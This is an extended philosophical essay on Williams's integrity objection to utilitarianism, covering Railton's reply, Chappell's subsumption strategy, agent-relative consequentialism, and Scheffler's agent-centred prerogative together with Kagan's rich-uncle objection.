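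Williams also thought there were good utilitarian reasons for people not to be utilitarians. A utilitarian will always do the least bad thing needed to prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, and the utilitarian must respond each time, until both are far worse off than necessary. People firmly disposed against pre-emptive action, even when it looks justified in the particular case, have a better chance of limiting the conflict. If enough arguments like this succeed, Williams concluded, utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". It would demand only that people think in whatever way is best, which might not be a utilitarian way at all, and he did not think such a view was worth calling utilitarianism.

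Scheffler combined this with the integrity objection into a dilemma. If consequentialists sharply separate their standard from people's motives, they can answer the objection, because a requirement can hardly cut a person off from her convictions if she is unaware of it. But then the theory plays no part in how people live. If they do not separate the two, the objection stands. Scheffler's book came out two years before Railton's article, but he credited conversations with Railton and an unpublished paper of his for much of the consequentialist's side of the argument, so he was assessing an early form of Railton's reply.

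That reply accepts that the theory might disappear but denies that this would refute it. Railton imagined an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thought this was not a problem for consequentialism, since it shows only that the conditions under which a theory is true differ from those under which people had better accept it. Scheffler noted that we take this distinction for granted elsewhere. For example, people who argue about whether to pursue nuclear weapons research do not suppose that a dangerous discovery would be false because it was dangerous.

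Many philosophers think morality is different because it has to be public. John Rawls made publicity a condition on any acceptable conception of right. On his view, we must judge a moral principle by imagining that everyone openly acknowledges it and lives by it. So if public knowledge of utilitarianism would damage people's self-esteem, a utilitarian may not avoid that harm by encouraging them to believe something else. Railton objected that the condition begs the question because it exempts adopting and spreading a moral theory from assessment by consequences. He also thought that insisting on publicity whatever its effects on people was remote from human concerns.

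Scheffler agreed that a definition of "morality" could not settle the matter. Rawls had claimed only that publicity seems a reasonable condition to impose, and a consequentialist can answer that it doesn't seem so to her. But Scheffler noted that the comparison with nuclear research will persuade only people who think moral truths are rather like scientific ones. Others hold that the content of moral principles depends on their role in people's life together. On that view, it is hard to see how a principle could be correct if it worked only while most people did not know it. Scheffler was sympathetic to this view, but he left open whether consequentialists may do without publicity, and therefore whether they really undermine integrity.

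Williams had a more political version of the worry. If a few people know the real basis of the moral practices that everyone else follows in good faith, they are like colonial administrators who govern a population through its own customs. Railton replied that no way of making decisions can be proof against abuse in all circumstances. This is true, but it does little to answer people who object to the secrecy itself.

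The demon example proves less than it seems to for either side. Philosophers call a moral theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people ought not to believe it or use it in deciding. Derek Parfit showed that any plausible theory could be self-effacing in strange enough circumstances, since Satan might threaten terrible suffering unless people stopped believing it. Venkatesh therefore asked whether utilitarianism is self-effacing for ordinary people in the actual world, and argued that it probably is not. A person who ought to have non-utilitarian motives and principles has to find out which ones, and the obvious way is to ask which would do the most good. She also has to revise them when her life changes. If Juan's wife left him, for example, his being a devoted husband in character would no longer do much good. And she will often be tempted to give up principles that require sacrifice,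 and is more likely to keep to them if she believes in the reason for having them.

The philosopher Holly Smith objected that if people are too badly informed to apply utilitarianism to single acts, they may also be too badly informed to choose principles by it. Venkatesh answered that we judge consequences better when we are calm and have time than in an emergency, and that people must choose their principles somehow. He was more doubtful about groups, since a society that taught and enforced utilitarianism might well do worse by utilitarian standards than one that did not, even if each person who accepted it privately did some good by it.

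If Venkatesh is right, Railton hardly needs the demon. Juan believes the standard and occasionally uses it to examine his life, so it neither vanishes nor has to be kept secret. But Railton then faces the other side of the dilemma. Williams had written that a person cannot both be spontaneous and uncalculating and reassure himself that in being so he is acting for the best. He later made a similar complaint about Hare's two-level view. Venkatesh replied with the example of Railton's tennis player, who combines the two attitudes.

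Venkatesh saw that the comparison is limited. While he plays, the tennis player need only be moved by love of the game, whereas a devoted husband may well believe that it is right to do things out of love for his wife, and this belief will sometimes contradict his theory. Venkatesh thought it could be rational to live with such a contradiction. Railton's Juan avoids it on the extra trip because he knows the trip is wrong, but he therefore acts against his own moral judgement.

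Venkatesh also conceded that one form of the integrity objection survives his defence, since utilitarians still cannot have commitments in Williams's strict sense. Railton would say that being ready to reconsider a marriage in some circumstances does not make it expendable. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley later denied this for friendship, arguing that a real friend would not place a condition like Juan's on the relationship.

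Railton made a large concession to Williams in his last footnote. Doing the right thing would sometimes require acting against a person or project that someone could not oppose without devastating the self. Railton wrote that refusing would still be wrong, though not always blameworthy, but that it might be the most reasonable thing to do from that person's own standpoint.

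## Consequentialist replies that keep the impartial aim in view

Railton's Juan can love his wife partly because he seldom thinks about the standard he believes justifies his way of life. Other consequentialists have tried to answer Williams without separating the standard from a person's everyday motives. Some argue that a person can care most about the general good, or that loving particular people is already part of caring about everyone. Others count integrity among the things that make outcomes better or worse. Venkatesh agrees with Williams that utilitarians cannot have commitments, but argues that people would be right to do without them.

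### The general good as a person's own project

Suppose a woman organises vaccination campaigns, lives on a fraction of her salary, and changes her country or line of work whenever she learns that she could do more good elsewhere. She is the kind of person Venkatesh had in mind. Her own deepest project is the general good, so by Williams's account she has integrity.

Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) contains an answer to this. He wrote that if nobody had any projects besides the utilitarian one, it "would have nothing to work on, and would be vacuous".

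This argument shows only that somebody must have other projects, not that the utilitarian herself must, just as a matchmaker needs clients who want to marry but can stay single. Williams also allowed that agreeable experiences count towards a good outcome even when they satisfy nobody's project. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, therefore rejects the charge of vacuity, since well-being can come from things other than the pursuit of commitments. Derek Parfit imagined lives with nothing in them but muzak and potatoes. Such people might have no deep attachment to either, but they could still prefer muzak to silence and potatoes to gruel, so a utilitarian would still know how to benefit them.

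Williams's answer does show that not everyone could live like the campaign organiser. If everyone's one deep aim were to help others achieve theirs, there would be little to help with beyond comfort and pleasure. But that is no objection to her living this way while most people don't.

Another worry is that a utilitarian has no self left to be true to. Virginia Woolf described a Victorian ideal of womanhood, the Angel in the House, who took the worst piece of the chicken, sat in the draught and "never had a mind or a wish of her own". Woolf thought such a woman could not do creative work. Venkatesh replies in his thesis that utilitarians would seldom have reason to live like this, because most people know their own needs better than a stranger's and are better placed to meet them, and they do more good over a lifetime if they develop their own abilities. He also points out that the Angel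 is not impartial, because she counts herself for less than everyone else.

These points protect the organiser's meals and her education, but Williams's complaint was that other people's projects determine what a utilitarian does. Other people's projects do determine what the organiser does. They also determine what a nurse does, since her day depends almost entirely on who has fallen ill, but her work is just as much her own if nursing is what she wants to do.

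Some critics doubt that anyone can care about the general good from their own point of view. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people could reach an impartial standpoint only by leaving out their own situation, feelings and ties. Against this, Venkatesh cites Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist monk who tried to make his readers impartial by having them think about themselves. Śāntideva reasoned that a hand protects a foot, although it does not feel the foot's pain, because both belong to one body, and that other people's suffering is just like one's own. He also argued that there is no self for suffering to belong to, but Venkatesh leaves that argument aside as too controversial. Venkatesh uses the other thoughts to illustrate how a person might become impartial without ignoring who they are, not to prove that we should be impartial.

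If the organiser is consistent, she must be ready to give up even her utilitarian project when that would do more good, as it would in the case of Railton's demon. Venkatesh mentions that this readiness may simply be part of commitment to the general good, or may show that nobody can be committed to it. The first seems more plausible, since a mother who lets another family adopt her child for the child's sake can still have been devoted to the child.

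The main weakness of the reply is that it helps few people. It doesn't help George to hear that someone with a different deepest project would feel no conflict. Venkatesh himself sets the reply aside on similar grounds, because those whom Williams persuaded want a morality that leaves room for commitments to something other than morality.

### Caring about people one at a time

*The Alienation Objection*, the utilitarianism.net article, describes a reply that could help more people, which it calls the subsumption strategy and credits to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. On this view, total well-being matters only because each person matters. A utilitarian who says she wants the greatest total is summarizing many separate wishes, one for Anne to do well, one for Bob, and so on. So if I visit a friend in hospital because it will cheer him up, I act for the reason that makes the visit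 good, and I don't need a second, impersonal one.

In *The Right Wrong-Makers*, Chappell (2020) sets out two assumptions behind the alienation objection. The first is that a good person is moved by the features that make her act right, and the second is that a theory's formula for right action states those features. The consequentialist formula is that an act is right if it produces the most value, so a good consequentialist visiting her friend would be moved by the thought of producing the most value. Railton in effect denied that people's motives have to match what makes their acts right. Chappell thinks they should match, but denies that the formula states what makes an act right.

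Suppose I kick Joe in the shins for no reason. The kick is wrong because it hurt Joe. On the consequentialist view it also failed to produce the most value, but that is true of every wrong act. It makes no moral difference which shin I kicked, but it does matter whether I kicked Joe or Jane, because they are separate people and each would have had a separate complaint. So the formula that wrong acts fail to produce the most value summarizes reasons that concern particular people.

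A utilitarian can care about each person or only about total welfare, and the difference shows in how she feels when she cannot help everyone. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell describes Connie, who has enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people. Since the total will be the same whichever she saves, Connie is indifferent, as though she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this is a deep moral mistake. Connie wants only the total, and the two people are interchangeable means to it. A utilitarian who wanted each of them to live would also save just one, but she would be torn and would have something to regret afterwards. Similarly, if she imposes a small loss on one person to give another a larger benefit, the loss is still regrettable for his sake, unlike the five dollars someone spends to get ten.

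No one can have a separate wish for each of eight billion people. Chappell describes a general concern for strangers as a placeholder for the particular concern we would form if we knew them. The utilitarianism.net article adds that we need not conclude that we care too much about our friends. Because we pay attention to our friends and mostly ignore strangers, our concern for friends is probably nearer to what everybody deserves.

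Chappell's proposal improves on Railton's account of John. John could now say that he looks after Anne for her own sake, and this would be true of his theory as well as of him. But the proposal changes a utilitarian's reasons for acting without changing the acts. If John could do slightly more good for a stranger, he ought to leave Anne and go, though he may regret it. Caring about strangers as much as he cares about Anne would not help her, since she would then matter to him no more than anybody else.

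Scheffler pressed this point in 2010, in a passage that Venkatesh discusses in his thesis. Scheffler wrote that valuing a project of one's own partly means seeing it as giving one reasons that other people's projects do not. If I have no more reason to attend to my projects than to yours, it no longer makes sense to call them mine. Venkatesh answers that valuing can differ in kind as well as in degree. I *pursue* my own projects and *assist* in yours, even if I value them equally. He adds that people can have non-moral reasons, as a footballer has a reason to shoot at goal whether or not scoring would add to the world's happiness. Such reasons may be enough to make a project mine, but they give it little protection, because Venkatesh also thinks that people who take morality seriously should be ready to revise them in light of overall well-being.

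The article also admits that hobbies and sports are plausibly valuable only for the happiness and company they bring, and that a fan who dwelt on this might lose her enthusiasm. It repeats Railton's advice not to think about it too much, and argues that regarding a hobby as a means is not a moral error. That may be right, but Williams's list of commitments included a person's own genius and the pursuit of danger, and people who live for those things would not call them hobbies.

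George's case is harder still. He presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people. If he thinks about those people one by one, as Chappell recommends, he will see that they are safer if he takes the job than if a zealous rival does. Direct concern for the victims gives him a more personal reason to join the laboratory, but it gives no weight to his objection to doing the work himself.

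### Integrity as part of a good outcome

Consequentialists need not measure outcomes by happiness alone, so they could count George's loss of integrity as bad in itself. Most people would not welcome someone's death in the prime of life even if a slightly happier person took his place. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell suggests that utilitarians can agree, because death also cuts short the person's plans and projects, which they can count as a harm beyond the loss of future happiness. By similar reasoning, an outcome is worse if George abandons something he has built his life around.

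Ridge (2001), in *Agent-neutral Consequentialism from the Inside-out*, examined whether a consequentialist can care about integrity in all the ways she should. He borrowed Stephen Darwall's distinction between moral theories built from the outside in, which start with the value of states of affairs and explain why integrity matters by what it contributes to them, and those built from the inside out, which start with a virtuous person's concern for her own integrity. The second approach seems to give each person a special concern for her integrity just because it is hers, which is awkward for a consequentialist who thinks that an outcome has the same value whoever is judging it. Ridge argued that she can meet this challenge.

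In his notes he distinguishes two things that such a concern might involve. A person might give more weight to her acts' effects on her own character than to their effects on other people's characters, which a consequentialist of this kind cannot accept. Or she might insist on living only by principles that she endorses after careful reflection, including on the views of people who disagree with her. She could do that and still endorse consequentialism, as the campaign organiser presumably has.

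Ridge's subtitle refers to a concern for integrity "without self-indulgence". People who refuse to do something distasteful for the greater good are often accused of putting their own clean hands ahead of other people's welfare, a charge Williams discussed in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. A consequentialist who treats integrity as a good for everyone avoids this charge because she gives her own integrity no more weight than anyone else's.

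But that is also the proposal's flaw as an answer to Williams. Suppose that if George refuses the job, the laboratory will force two other chemists to take it, both as strongly opposed to chemical weapons as he is. If integrity is a good that everyone should promote, George should sacrifice his own to preserve theirs. Chappell notes the same difficulty about families in a footnote to *The Right Wrong-Makers*. If consequentialists value sons helping their fathers, a son ought to neglect his own father whenever doing so would enable two other sons to help theirs. Baker and Maguire's *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* argues more generally that many ideals, including integrity, friendship and community, involve non-consequentialist behaviour, and that consequentialism cannot by itself explain the authority of them all.

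Chappell's remedy for the case of the sons is agent-relative value, on which the same outcome can be better relative to one person than to another. Douglas Portmore develops such a theory in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He argues that each agent should rank the possible outcomes by how much reason she has to want each of them, and that a father has more reason to want his own child to survive than a stranger's. On this view, George may rank a world in which he works on chemical weapons below one in which his rival does, though a neutral observer would do the reverse. He may also put his own integrity above that of the two other chemists.

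This gives George the right to refuse, but it is doubtful whether the theory is still impartial. The same rule applies to everybody, so the rival too may put his own commitments first. But egoism is impartial in that sense too, since an egoist can hold that every person should do what is best for himself. The impartial moralists whom Williams attacked deny that "it is mine" is by itself a moral reason, and a ranking drawn up from George's position treats it as one. Portmore's kind of consequentialist can therefore answer the integrity objection only by dropping the impartiality that gave rise to it. Dropping it may be right, but utilitarians can hardly do the same.

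Allowing outcomes to be better relative to an agent also stretches the word "consequentialism" a long way. Williams's example of someone who is not a consequentialist was a man who keeps his promise although this will lead several others to break theirs. If outcomes can be better relative to him, the one in which he keeps his word may be the best relative to him, and he then counts as a consequentialist after all. Critics object that almost any moral view can be rewritten in this way.

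### Doing without commitment

In *Against commitment*, Venkatesh accepts Williams's conclusion but denies that it counts against utilitarianism. He objects only to commitments in Williams's strict sense, which a person does not ordinarily consider giving up. He has no objection to marriages, political causes or a love of opera that are not held in this way.

He starts from the fact that people depend on each other for their projects. A birdwatcher needs binoculars and a warm coat, which other people have made. She also needs a society that recognizes birdwatching as a pastime, since, as Joseph Raz pointed out, merely looking at birds does not make someone a birdwatcher. And many activities, such as art and science, would seem much less worthwhile if there were nobody else to benefit.

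Venkatesh then adds three moral principles that many non-utilitarians accept. The first is that we should at least consider saving people in our immediate vicinity from serious and urgent danger. He argues that in a global economy this vicinity should include people far away, such as the woman who stitched our trainers, and that some of them are always in danger. The second, which is Kantian in spirit, is that anyone who uses other people's work for her own projects should sometimes be prepared to give up those projects for their sake. The third, from Young, is that people whose actions help to sustain unjust structures share a responsibility to change them. For example, a follower of fashion who campaigns for garment workers is working for a world in which her own hobby might no longer be possible. Venkatesh argues that anyone who accepts any of these principles has to treat her projects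 as open to question, and so cannot object when utilitarians do the same.

Like Railton, he also replies to the complaint about alienation by arguing that unconditional commitment to a project can itself be alienating. If I refuse to consider giving up my project for others, I ignore them when I think about something they helped make possible. I am then alienated from them, and I also misunderstand my project. This seems a fair warning to some committed people, though a violinist can be well aware of what she owes her teachers and the makers of her instrument without asking whether she should stop playing.

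The main difficulty is that the three principles are much weaker than utilitarianism. A person could satisfy all of them while being prepared to give up her project only for a grave reason, such as saving a life or preventing a serious injustice. A utilitarian has to be prepared to give it up whenever doing so would increase total utility even slightly. Venkatesh replies that, given the extent of world poverty, grave reasons come up all the time, so a person's normal outlook has to include readiness to respond to them. But a person can accept that and still refuse to consider leaving her husband for a marginal gain elsewhere. Williams could reasonably say that she, unlike the utilitarian, is committed to her marriage.

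If commitments make most people's lives better, a utilitarian who rejects them seems to recommend a worse world. Venkatesh again answers with Feldman's skating pond example, in which only one adult should go out to rescue the child.

Some invented figures show how this could work for commitments. In a town of 1,000 people, each person's commitments are worth 100 units of well-being to her. Someone who gives hers up loses the 100 units but has time to help other people with theirs. Her help is worth 150 units if everyone else is still committed, and proportionally less as fewer committed people remain. When the first person gives up her commitments, the town loses 100 units and gains almost 150. If all 1,000 gave theirs up, there would be nobody left to help, and the town would lose all the well-being that came from commitments. The total is highest when 167 people have given up their commitments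 and 833 have kept them.

So a utilitarian can consistently want to live among committed people and not be one of them. But she cannot work out whether to be one of the 167 from the principle that she should do the most good unless she also knows what everyone else will do. The people who volunteer are also likely to be the most conscientious. The comparison with the pond understates the sacrifice, because the adult who rescues the child goes home that afternoon to whatever she cares about, whereas someone who gives up her commitments has to live without them. She keeps her integrity, in Williams's sense, only if helping the other 833 has become what her own life is about.

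## Scheffler: permission to favor one's own projects

Portmore let each person rank outcomes from her own standpoint. Scheffler kept a single impartial ranking but dropped the requirement that people always bring about the best outcome. He proposed an agent-centered prerogative, which permits each person to give her own projects more weight than they have in the impartial ranking, up to a limit. He took Williams to be objecting to the demand that people weigh their projects strictly in proportion to their impartial value, so this permission answers the objection directly.

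Consequentialists already had arguments for letting people look after themselves. Sidgwick thought that each person knows his own needs best and works hardest out of self-interest. John Stuart Mill thought that most people seldom get the chance to benefit the public at large. But these arguments show at most that attending to one's own affairs usually has the best results. Scheffler's prerogative would let the woman in the choir go on singing even if she knew she could do more good with her evenings.

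### Why time off is not enough

A simple way to grant such a permission would be to require people to do the most good they can for half of their time and leave them entirely free for the other half. Scheffler called this a protected zone and rejected it. It would make each person alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist. A father could favor his daughter on his free days, but on the others he would have to treat her as one child among millions. Scheffler took integrity to involve consistency between a person's values and actions within a unified personality, and nobody could achieve that while alternating in this way.

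The protected zone is also too lax, because it lets people do anything in their free half. One of Scheffler's examples is a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners, and whose values and actions might fit together perfectly. Scheffler was not sure whether this man lacks integrity or has it and integrity is not enough. Either way, he thought, morality need not make room for such a project. A better permission would apply throughout a person's life and would have limits.

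### The rule

Scheffler's rule compares how much better an outcome would be with what it would cost the person who has to bring it about. Suppose she would like to do P, but could do A instead, which would have a better outcome. She may do P if its outcome falls short of A's by no more than M times the sacrifice that A would require of her, where M is some fixed number. P has to pass this test against every better alternative. If V is the overall value of an outcome from the impartial standpoint and w is the agent's own well-being, the condition is:

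V(A) − V(P) ≤ M × [w(P) − w(A)]

If no other act passes, she has to do the one with the best outcome.

Suppose M is 10, and Thursday's rehearsal is worth 5 units of well-being to the choir member and nothing to anyone else. The figures in the table are invented.

| What she could do instead | Worth to her | Worth to others | Shortfall if she stays | Her sacrifice if she goes | Limit | May she stay? |
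|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the evening at a food bank | 0 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Spend the evening filling sandbags in a flood | 0 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 50 | No |
| Leave early to take a neighbour his medicine | 4 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 10 | No |

The errand for the neighbour does less good than an evening at the food bank, but she has to do it because she would give up so little. If she can deliver the medicine and still sing for most of the same Thursday evening, she may do that and leave the food bank to others. Going to the food bank would do only 6 units more good than the errand, and she would have to give up another 4 units to do it.

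This is an advantage over proposals that require people to do only a reasonable share of the good they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, such proposals would let someone refuse to do more even if it meant only pressing one button instead of another. They could also still require enormous sacrifices, because they ignore how much the helper gives up.

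The letter M comes from the American philosopher Shelly Kagan. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), a review of the book, he called Scheffler's wording garbled and restated the rule to compare the agent's sacrifice with the loss to other people. Scheffler used the same form in his essay "Prerogatives without Restrictions" (1992), which he revised for the second edition of his book. The two versions differ slightly because the 1982 rule uses the overall shortfall, which is the loss to others minus the agent's gain. If an evening at the food bank were worth 52 units to others, staying at the rehearsal would leave a shortfall of 47, which the 1982 rule permits, but the loss to others would exceed the 1992 limit of 50.

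Scheffler did not say how large M should be. He called the mathematical precision artificial, but he thought ordinary morality contains some rough weighting of this kind. He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. Some later philosophers let the weight rise with the stakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, I might have to put up with a headache once the benefit to others was five times as great, but could refuse to lose my legs unless the benefit was twenty or thirty times as great.

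The rule can forbid generosity. Suppose the choir member can either have 10 units for herself or give 9 to a friend. Keeping the 10 has the better outcome and involves no sacrifice, so the rule requires it. Most people would think she may give her friend the 9 instead. Scheffler wanted to leave room for devotion to others as well as private pleasures, but his rule counts only what the agent herself stands to lose.

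### A permission without prohibitions

Adding the prerogative to consequentialism gives what Scheffler called a hybrid theory, which always permits a person to bring about the best outcome but does not always require it. The theory therefore has no agent-centered restrictions, which are rules against doing certain things even when doing them would have the best outcome. A restriction on killing, for example, would forbid someone to commit one murder even if that were the only way to prevent five others.

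These two ways of departing from consequentialism can be combined or kept apart:

| | Must bring about the best outcome unless a restriction forbids it | May favour her own projects within limits |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Consequentialism | Scheffler's hybrid theory |
| Restrictions | W. D. Ross's theory | Ordinary morality |

Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, held that people have duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but must otherwise do the most good they can. His theory forbids killings like Jim's more readily than utilitarianism does, but it could still require the choir member to give up her evenings.

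Scheffler argued that respecting integrity requires the prerogative but not restrictions. The woman who organises vaccination campaigns, for example, does so because the general good is her deepest project. Requiring everyone to live like her might alienate other people from their convictions, but allowing her to live that way alienates nobody. The same is true of letting someone give up a cherished project out of generosity. So a theory can respect integrity without ever forbidding people to do what is best.

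One difficulty is that the hybrid theory also permits people to use force for the greater good. The choir member may choose to go to rehearsal, but a neighbour might be permitted to drag her to the food bank instead if that would have the best outcome. Scheffler replied that force usually has bad effects that make it a worse option than it looks. He added that Williams had objected to what a theory requires of the agent herself, and that victims of force have a different complaint. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it means that the prerogative protects people's commitments only against the demands of morality, not against their neighbours.

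Promises and family ties needed separate treatment, because someone who may favour her own interests could otherwise break a promise whenever keeping it became a nuisance. Scheffler suggested that a person who makes a promise, or freely takes on another special obligation, ordinarily gives up the prerogative towards the people she is obligated to. She may still break a promise if doing so has the best outcome, but not just to suit herself.

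Scheffler left out restrictions because they are hard to explain. If murder is so terrible, it seems that people should try to minimize the number of murders. A defender of restrictions has to explain why someone who cares about preventing murder should refuse to commit one even when doing so would prevent five. Scheffler thought that saying the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save only restates what needs explaining. He did not deny that restrictions have a strong intuitive appeal, but he thought no one had found a good rationale for them.

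Scheffler's critics might reply that if the agent's own standpoint matters enough to justify a prerogative, it should justify restrictions too. Jonathan Bennett's *Two Departures from Consequentialism* questions whether prerogatives and restrictions belong together under the label "agent-centered". If they have little in common, it is easier to see how someone could accept one without the other.

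### Two ways to take account of a point of view

Scheffler based his case for the prerogative on the special concern people have for their own projects, which he called the independence of the personal point of view. He did not rest it on the integrity objection because he thought a consequentialist might escape that objection by separating her standard from people's motives, and he wanted a rationale that would hold even then. If a singer's choir folds, the impartial ranking includes her disappointment as one loss among many. The choir then has no further importance from the impartial standpoint, but it still matters to her.

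A consequentialist can take account of this fact in how she ranks outcomes. She can treat giving up a project as a real hardship, prefer outcomes in which as many people as possible carry out their plans as successfully as possible, and require everyone to bring such outcomes about. Scheffler called this the maximization strategy. Under his own strategy, which he called the liberation strategy, a person's concerns help determine what she may do even after the ranking has taken account of them.

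The two strategies diverge when one person's project stands in the way of several others'. Suppose that if the choir member gave up her place, three equally keen singers could join some other choir. A consequentialist who follows the maximization strategy will ask her to leave, and can claim to take people's projects more seriously than Scheffler, who would let three people lose what she keeps. Scheffler thought the consequentialist's position reasonable. It treats the personal point of view as important because that point of view affects what makes a life go well. On his own view, it also matters that people do not act from the impartial standpoint, and morality should reflect this by not demanding that they always do so. He concluded that each strategy is rational given what its supporters find important, and claimed only that the prerogative has a rationale, not that everyone must accept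 it.

Kagan denied that Scheffler had shown even this much. The maximization strategy has an obvious basis, since abandoning a project can hurt, and anyone who cares about people's welfare will count the hurt. But it is not clear why people's partiality to their own projects should make it permissible to act on it, since people are also partial to their grudges. Kagan also pointed out that a limited prerogative does not really match the way people care about their projects. Only an egoist would give the personal point of view complete independence, so Scheffler needed to explain why morality should grant it partial independence.

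Scheffler had conceded in the book that his rationale does not rule out an egoistic prerogative, and he left the question of what is wrong with egoism outside his project. Kagan suggested two arguments that might do better, though he was not sure either could succeed. One is that a general requirement to do the most good could not motivate people in the way a genuine moral requirement must. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable and need some freedom from impartial demands to exist.

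Other philosophers have since defended this permission on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard argues that people's bodies, time and belongings would not truly be theirs if they had to hand them over whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. Another argument, associated with Frances Kamm, is that a person who always had to do what was best would matter only as a means to the general good. These arguments do more than Scheffler's to explain why other people's needs should not always prevail. But they would equally protect a woman who spends her Thursdays watching television, so they give no special protection to the commitments that concerned Williams.

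### The rich uncle

The best-known objection to the prerogative is Kagan's argument that it would permit an agent to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Under Scheffler's rule, the size of other people's losses matters, but not whether the agent causes them or merely fails to prevent them. A smaller M would not solve the problem, since most people think they need not spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and any M large enough to let them keep the money would also let them kill for it.

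Suppose that a life is worth 1,000 units and $10,000 is worth 20 units to me. If M is 50, I may keep my money while the stranger dies, because 1,000 is no more than 50 times 20. But killing my uncle would also mean a loss of 1,000 units and bring me 20, so I may kill him. If M is 49, I may not kill my uncle, but I must pay to save the stranger. Most people believe that I may keep the money but may not kill my uncle, and no value of M gives both results. Ordinary morality gives both by restricting killing, but Scheffler's theory has no restrictions.

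The objection also undermines one of Scheffler's reasons for preferring his rule to a protected zone, which was that the rule would exclude projects like the sadist's. As Kagan noted, the rule limits only the size of the loss to others, not the kind of project a person may pursue. If M is 10, a man may be cruel for enjoyment as long as his victims' suffering is no more than ten times as great as his enjoyment.

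In his 1992 essay, Scheffler first questioned whether the sacrifices Kagan compared were equal. Refraining from harming people usually requires a much smaller sacrifice than helping them. Not posting poisoned food parcels to a distant country costs me nothing, but feeding the people there would take a good deal of my money. Kagan had chosen a case in which the sums of money are equal, but people usually mind losing what they have more than going without what they never had. Someone who murders a relative for money is also likely to suffer horror, shame and perhaps prison. If these leave the inheritance worth little or nothing to the murderer, the rule forbids the murder and may still let him keep the $10,000 he already has.

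Scheffler considered the objection that a psychopath would feel no horror or shame, so the rule would permit him to kill while forbidding people who have scruples. If everyone came to accept a hybrid theory, ordinary people might also lose their scruples about killing and gain the same permission. He answered that our special horror of killing may not depend on any moral theory, that some of the penalties do not depend on the murderer's feelings, and that feeling no qualms does not show that a murder is good for the murderer. These are reasonable points about murderers, but they leave the uncle's safety depending on what his death would do to his nephew, whereas most people think the murder is wrong because of what it does to the uncle.

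Scheffler next argued that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely failed to give large sums to strangers. This gives a hybrid theorist a reason to forbid killing for profit, but no single murder has such consequences. She would therefore have to apply her test to general rules instead of single acts, balancing the rules' effects on everyone against the burdens they place on the people who must follow them. Scheffler did not claim to have worked out how to do this.

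The most direct solution is to change the prerogative. On what Scheffler called the no-harm version, a person may give her own interests extra weight only if she does not harm others in doing so, and she may harm someone only if that brings about the best available outcome. In Scheffler's example, a man called Edward has three options. The first, which he likes best, would have the worst results but harm nobody. The second would have better results but require him to harm someone. The third would have the best results but require an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Edward may take the first or the third, but not the second.

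Scheffler held this no-harm version in his 1977 doctoral thesis but later gave it up, because he came to think that any good reason for forbidding people to harm others for their own ends would also be a reason for full restrictions, which he thought had no good rationale. By 1992 he no longer found this convincing. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, learn and obey than requirements to help, and they fit the way people naturally think about responsibility. These are sensible grounds for excluding harm to others from a permission, but they give no reason to forbid a harm that would have the best outcome. Scheffler claimed only that there could be such reasons, and that the no-harm version is therefore consistent.

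That seems enough to answer Kagan, though the hybrid theory still has uncomfortable implications. If I would spend the inheritance on saving two strangers and had no better way of saving them, the theory would still permit me to kill my uncle. Some critics concluded that a prerogative must come with restrictions, and others that nobody should depart from consequentialism. Scheffler accepted that hybrid theories conflict with firm moral convictions, but noted that consequentialists are in no position to object to this. He cared less about winning converts than about challenging consequentialists to explain why only the impartial standpoint counts, and defenders of ordinary morality to explain their restrictions.

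A more recent argument, made by Sobel in 2007, threatens the separation of prerogatives from restrictions in another way. If morality requires me to die to save two strangers, people count my death against the requirement, but if it permits me to live, they do not count the strangers' deaths against the permission. Sobel argued that this presupposes the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. If so, anyone who defends a prerogative by complaining that morality demands too much is relying on a distinction that Scheffler's original theory did without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, all that matters is that the burden falls on the person who has the duty. A duty not to kill an innocent person even to save my own life is very demanding, although in obeying it I merely allow myself to die. This reply seems right, and it lets Scheffler complain about excessive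 demands without first accepting a restriction on harming.

### Is a permission what a committed person needs?

Marshall thinks that no adjustment to the prerogative will help, because Scheffler set out to lighten a burden, which was not what Williams was complaining about. A theorist who permits a person to act on her commitments still claims the authority to decide whether they give her reasons. Williams imagined a man who saves his wife and reflects that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, and called this reflection "one thought too many". Marshall argues that a hybrid theorist would have the rescuer think exactly that.

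That is not quite fair to Scheffler. As Railton had insisted, a theory of what people may do is not automatically a theory of what they should think about. The rescuer can act out of love, without thinking about the prerogative, and be within his rights. The hybrid theory also improves on Railton's position. Suppose that half of the 10 units of good from Juan's extra trip to see Linda go to Juan himself. The donation would be 30 units better, but Juan would lose 5 by giving up the trip, so any M of 6 or more permits him to go. Railton had to call the trip wrong, but if Juan accepted Scheffler's theory, he could go with a clear conscience.

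But Juan gets this result only because he enjoys seeing Linda. If he expected a miserable weekend and went purely for her sake, he would sacrifice nothing by staying at home, and the rule would not cover him. Scheffler could extend it to include losses to people close to the agent, but it would still measure a commitment by what someone stands to lose. Here Marshall is more persuasive in objecting that Scheffler treats commitments like ordinary desires. A person can decide to stop wanting something she wants very much, but she cannot simply decide to stop thinking that something is wrong.

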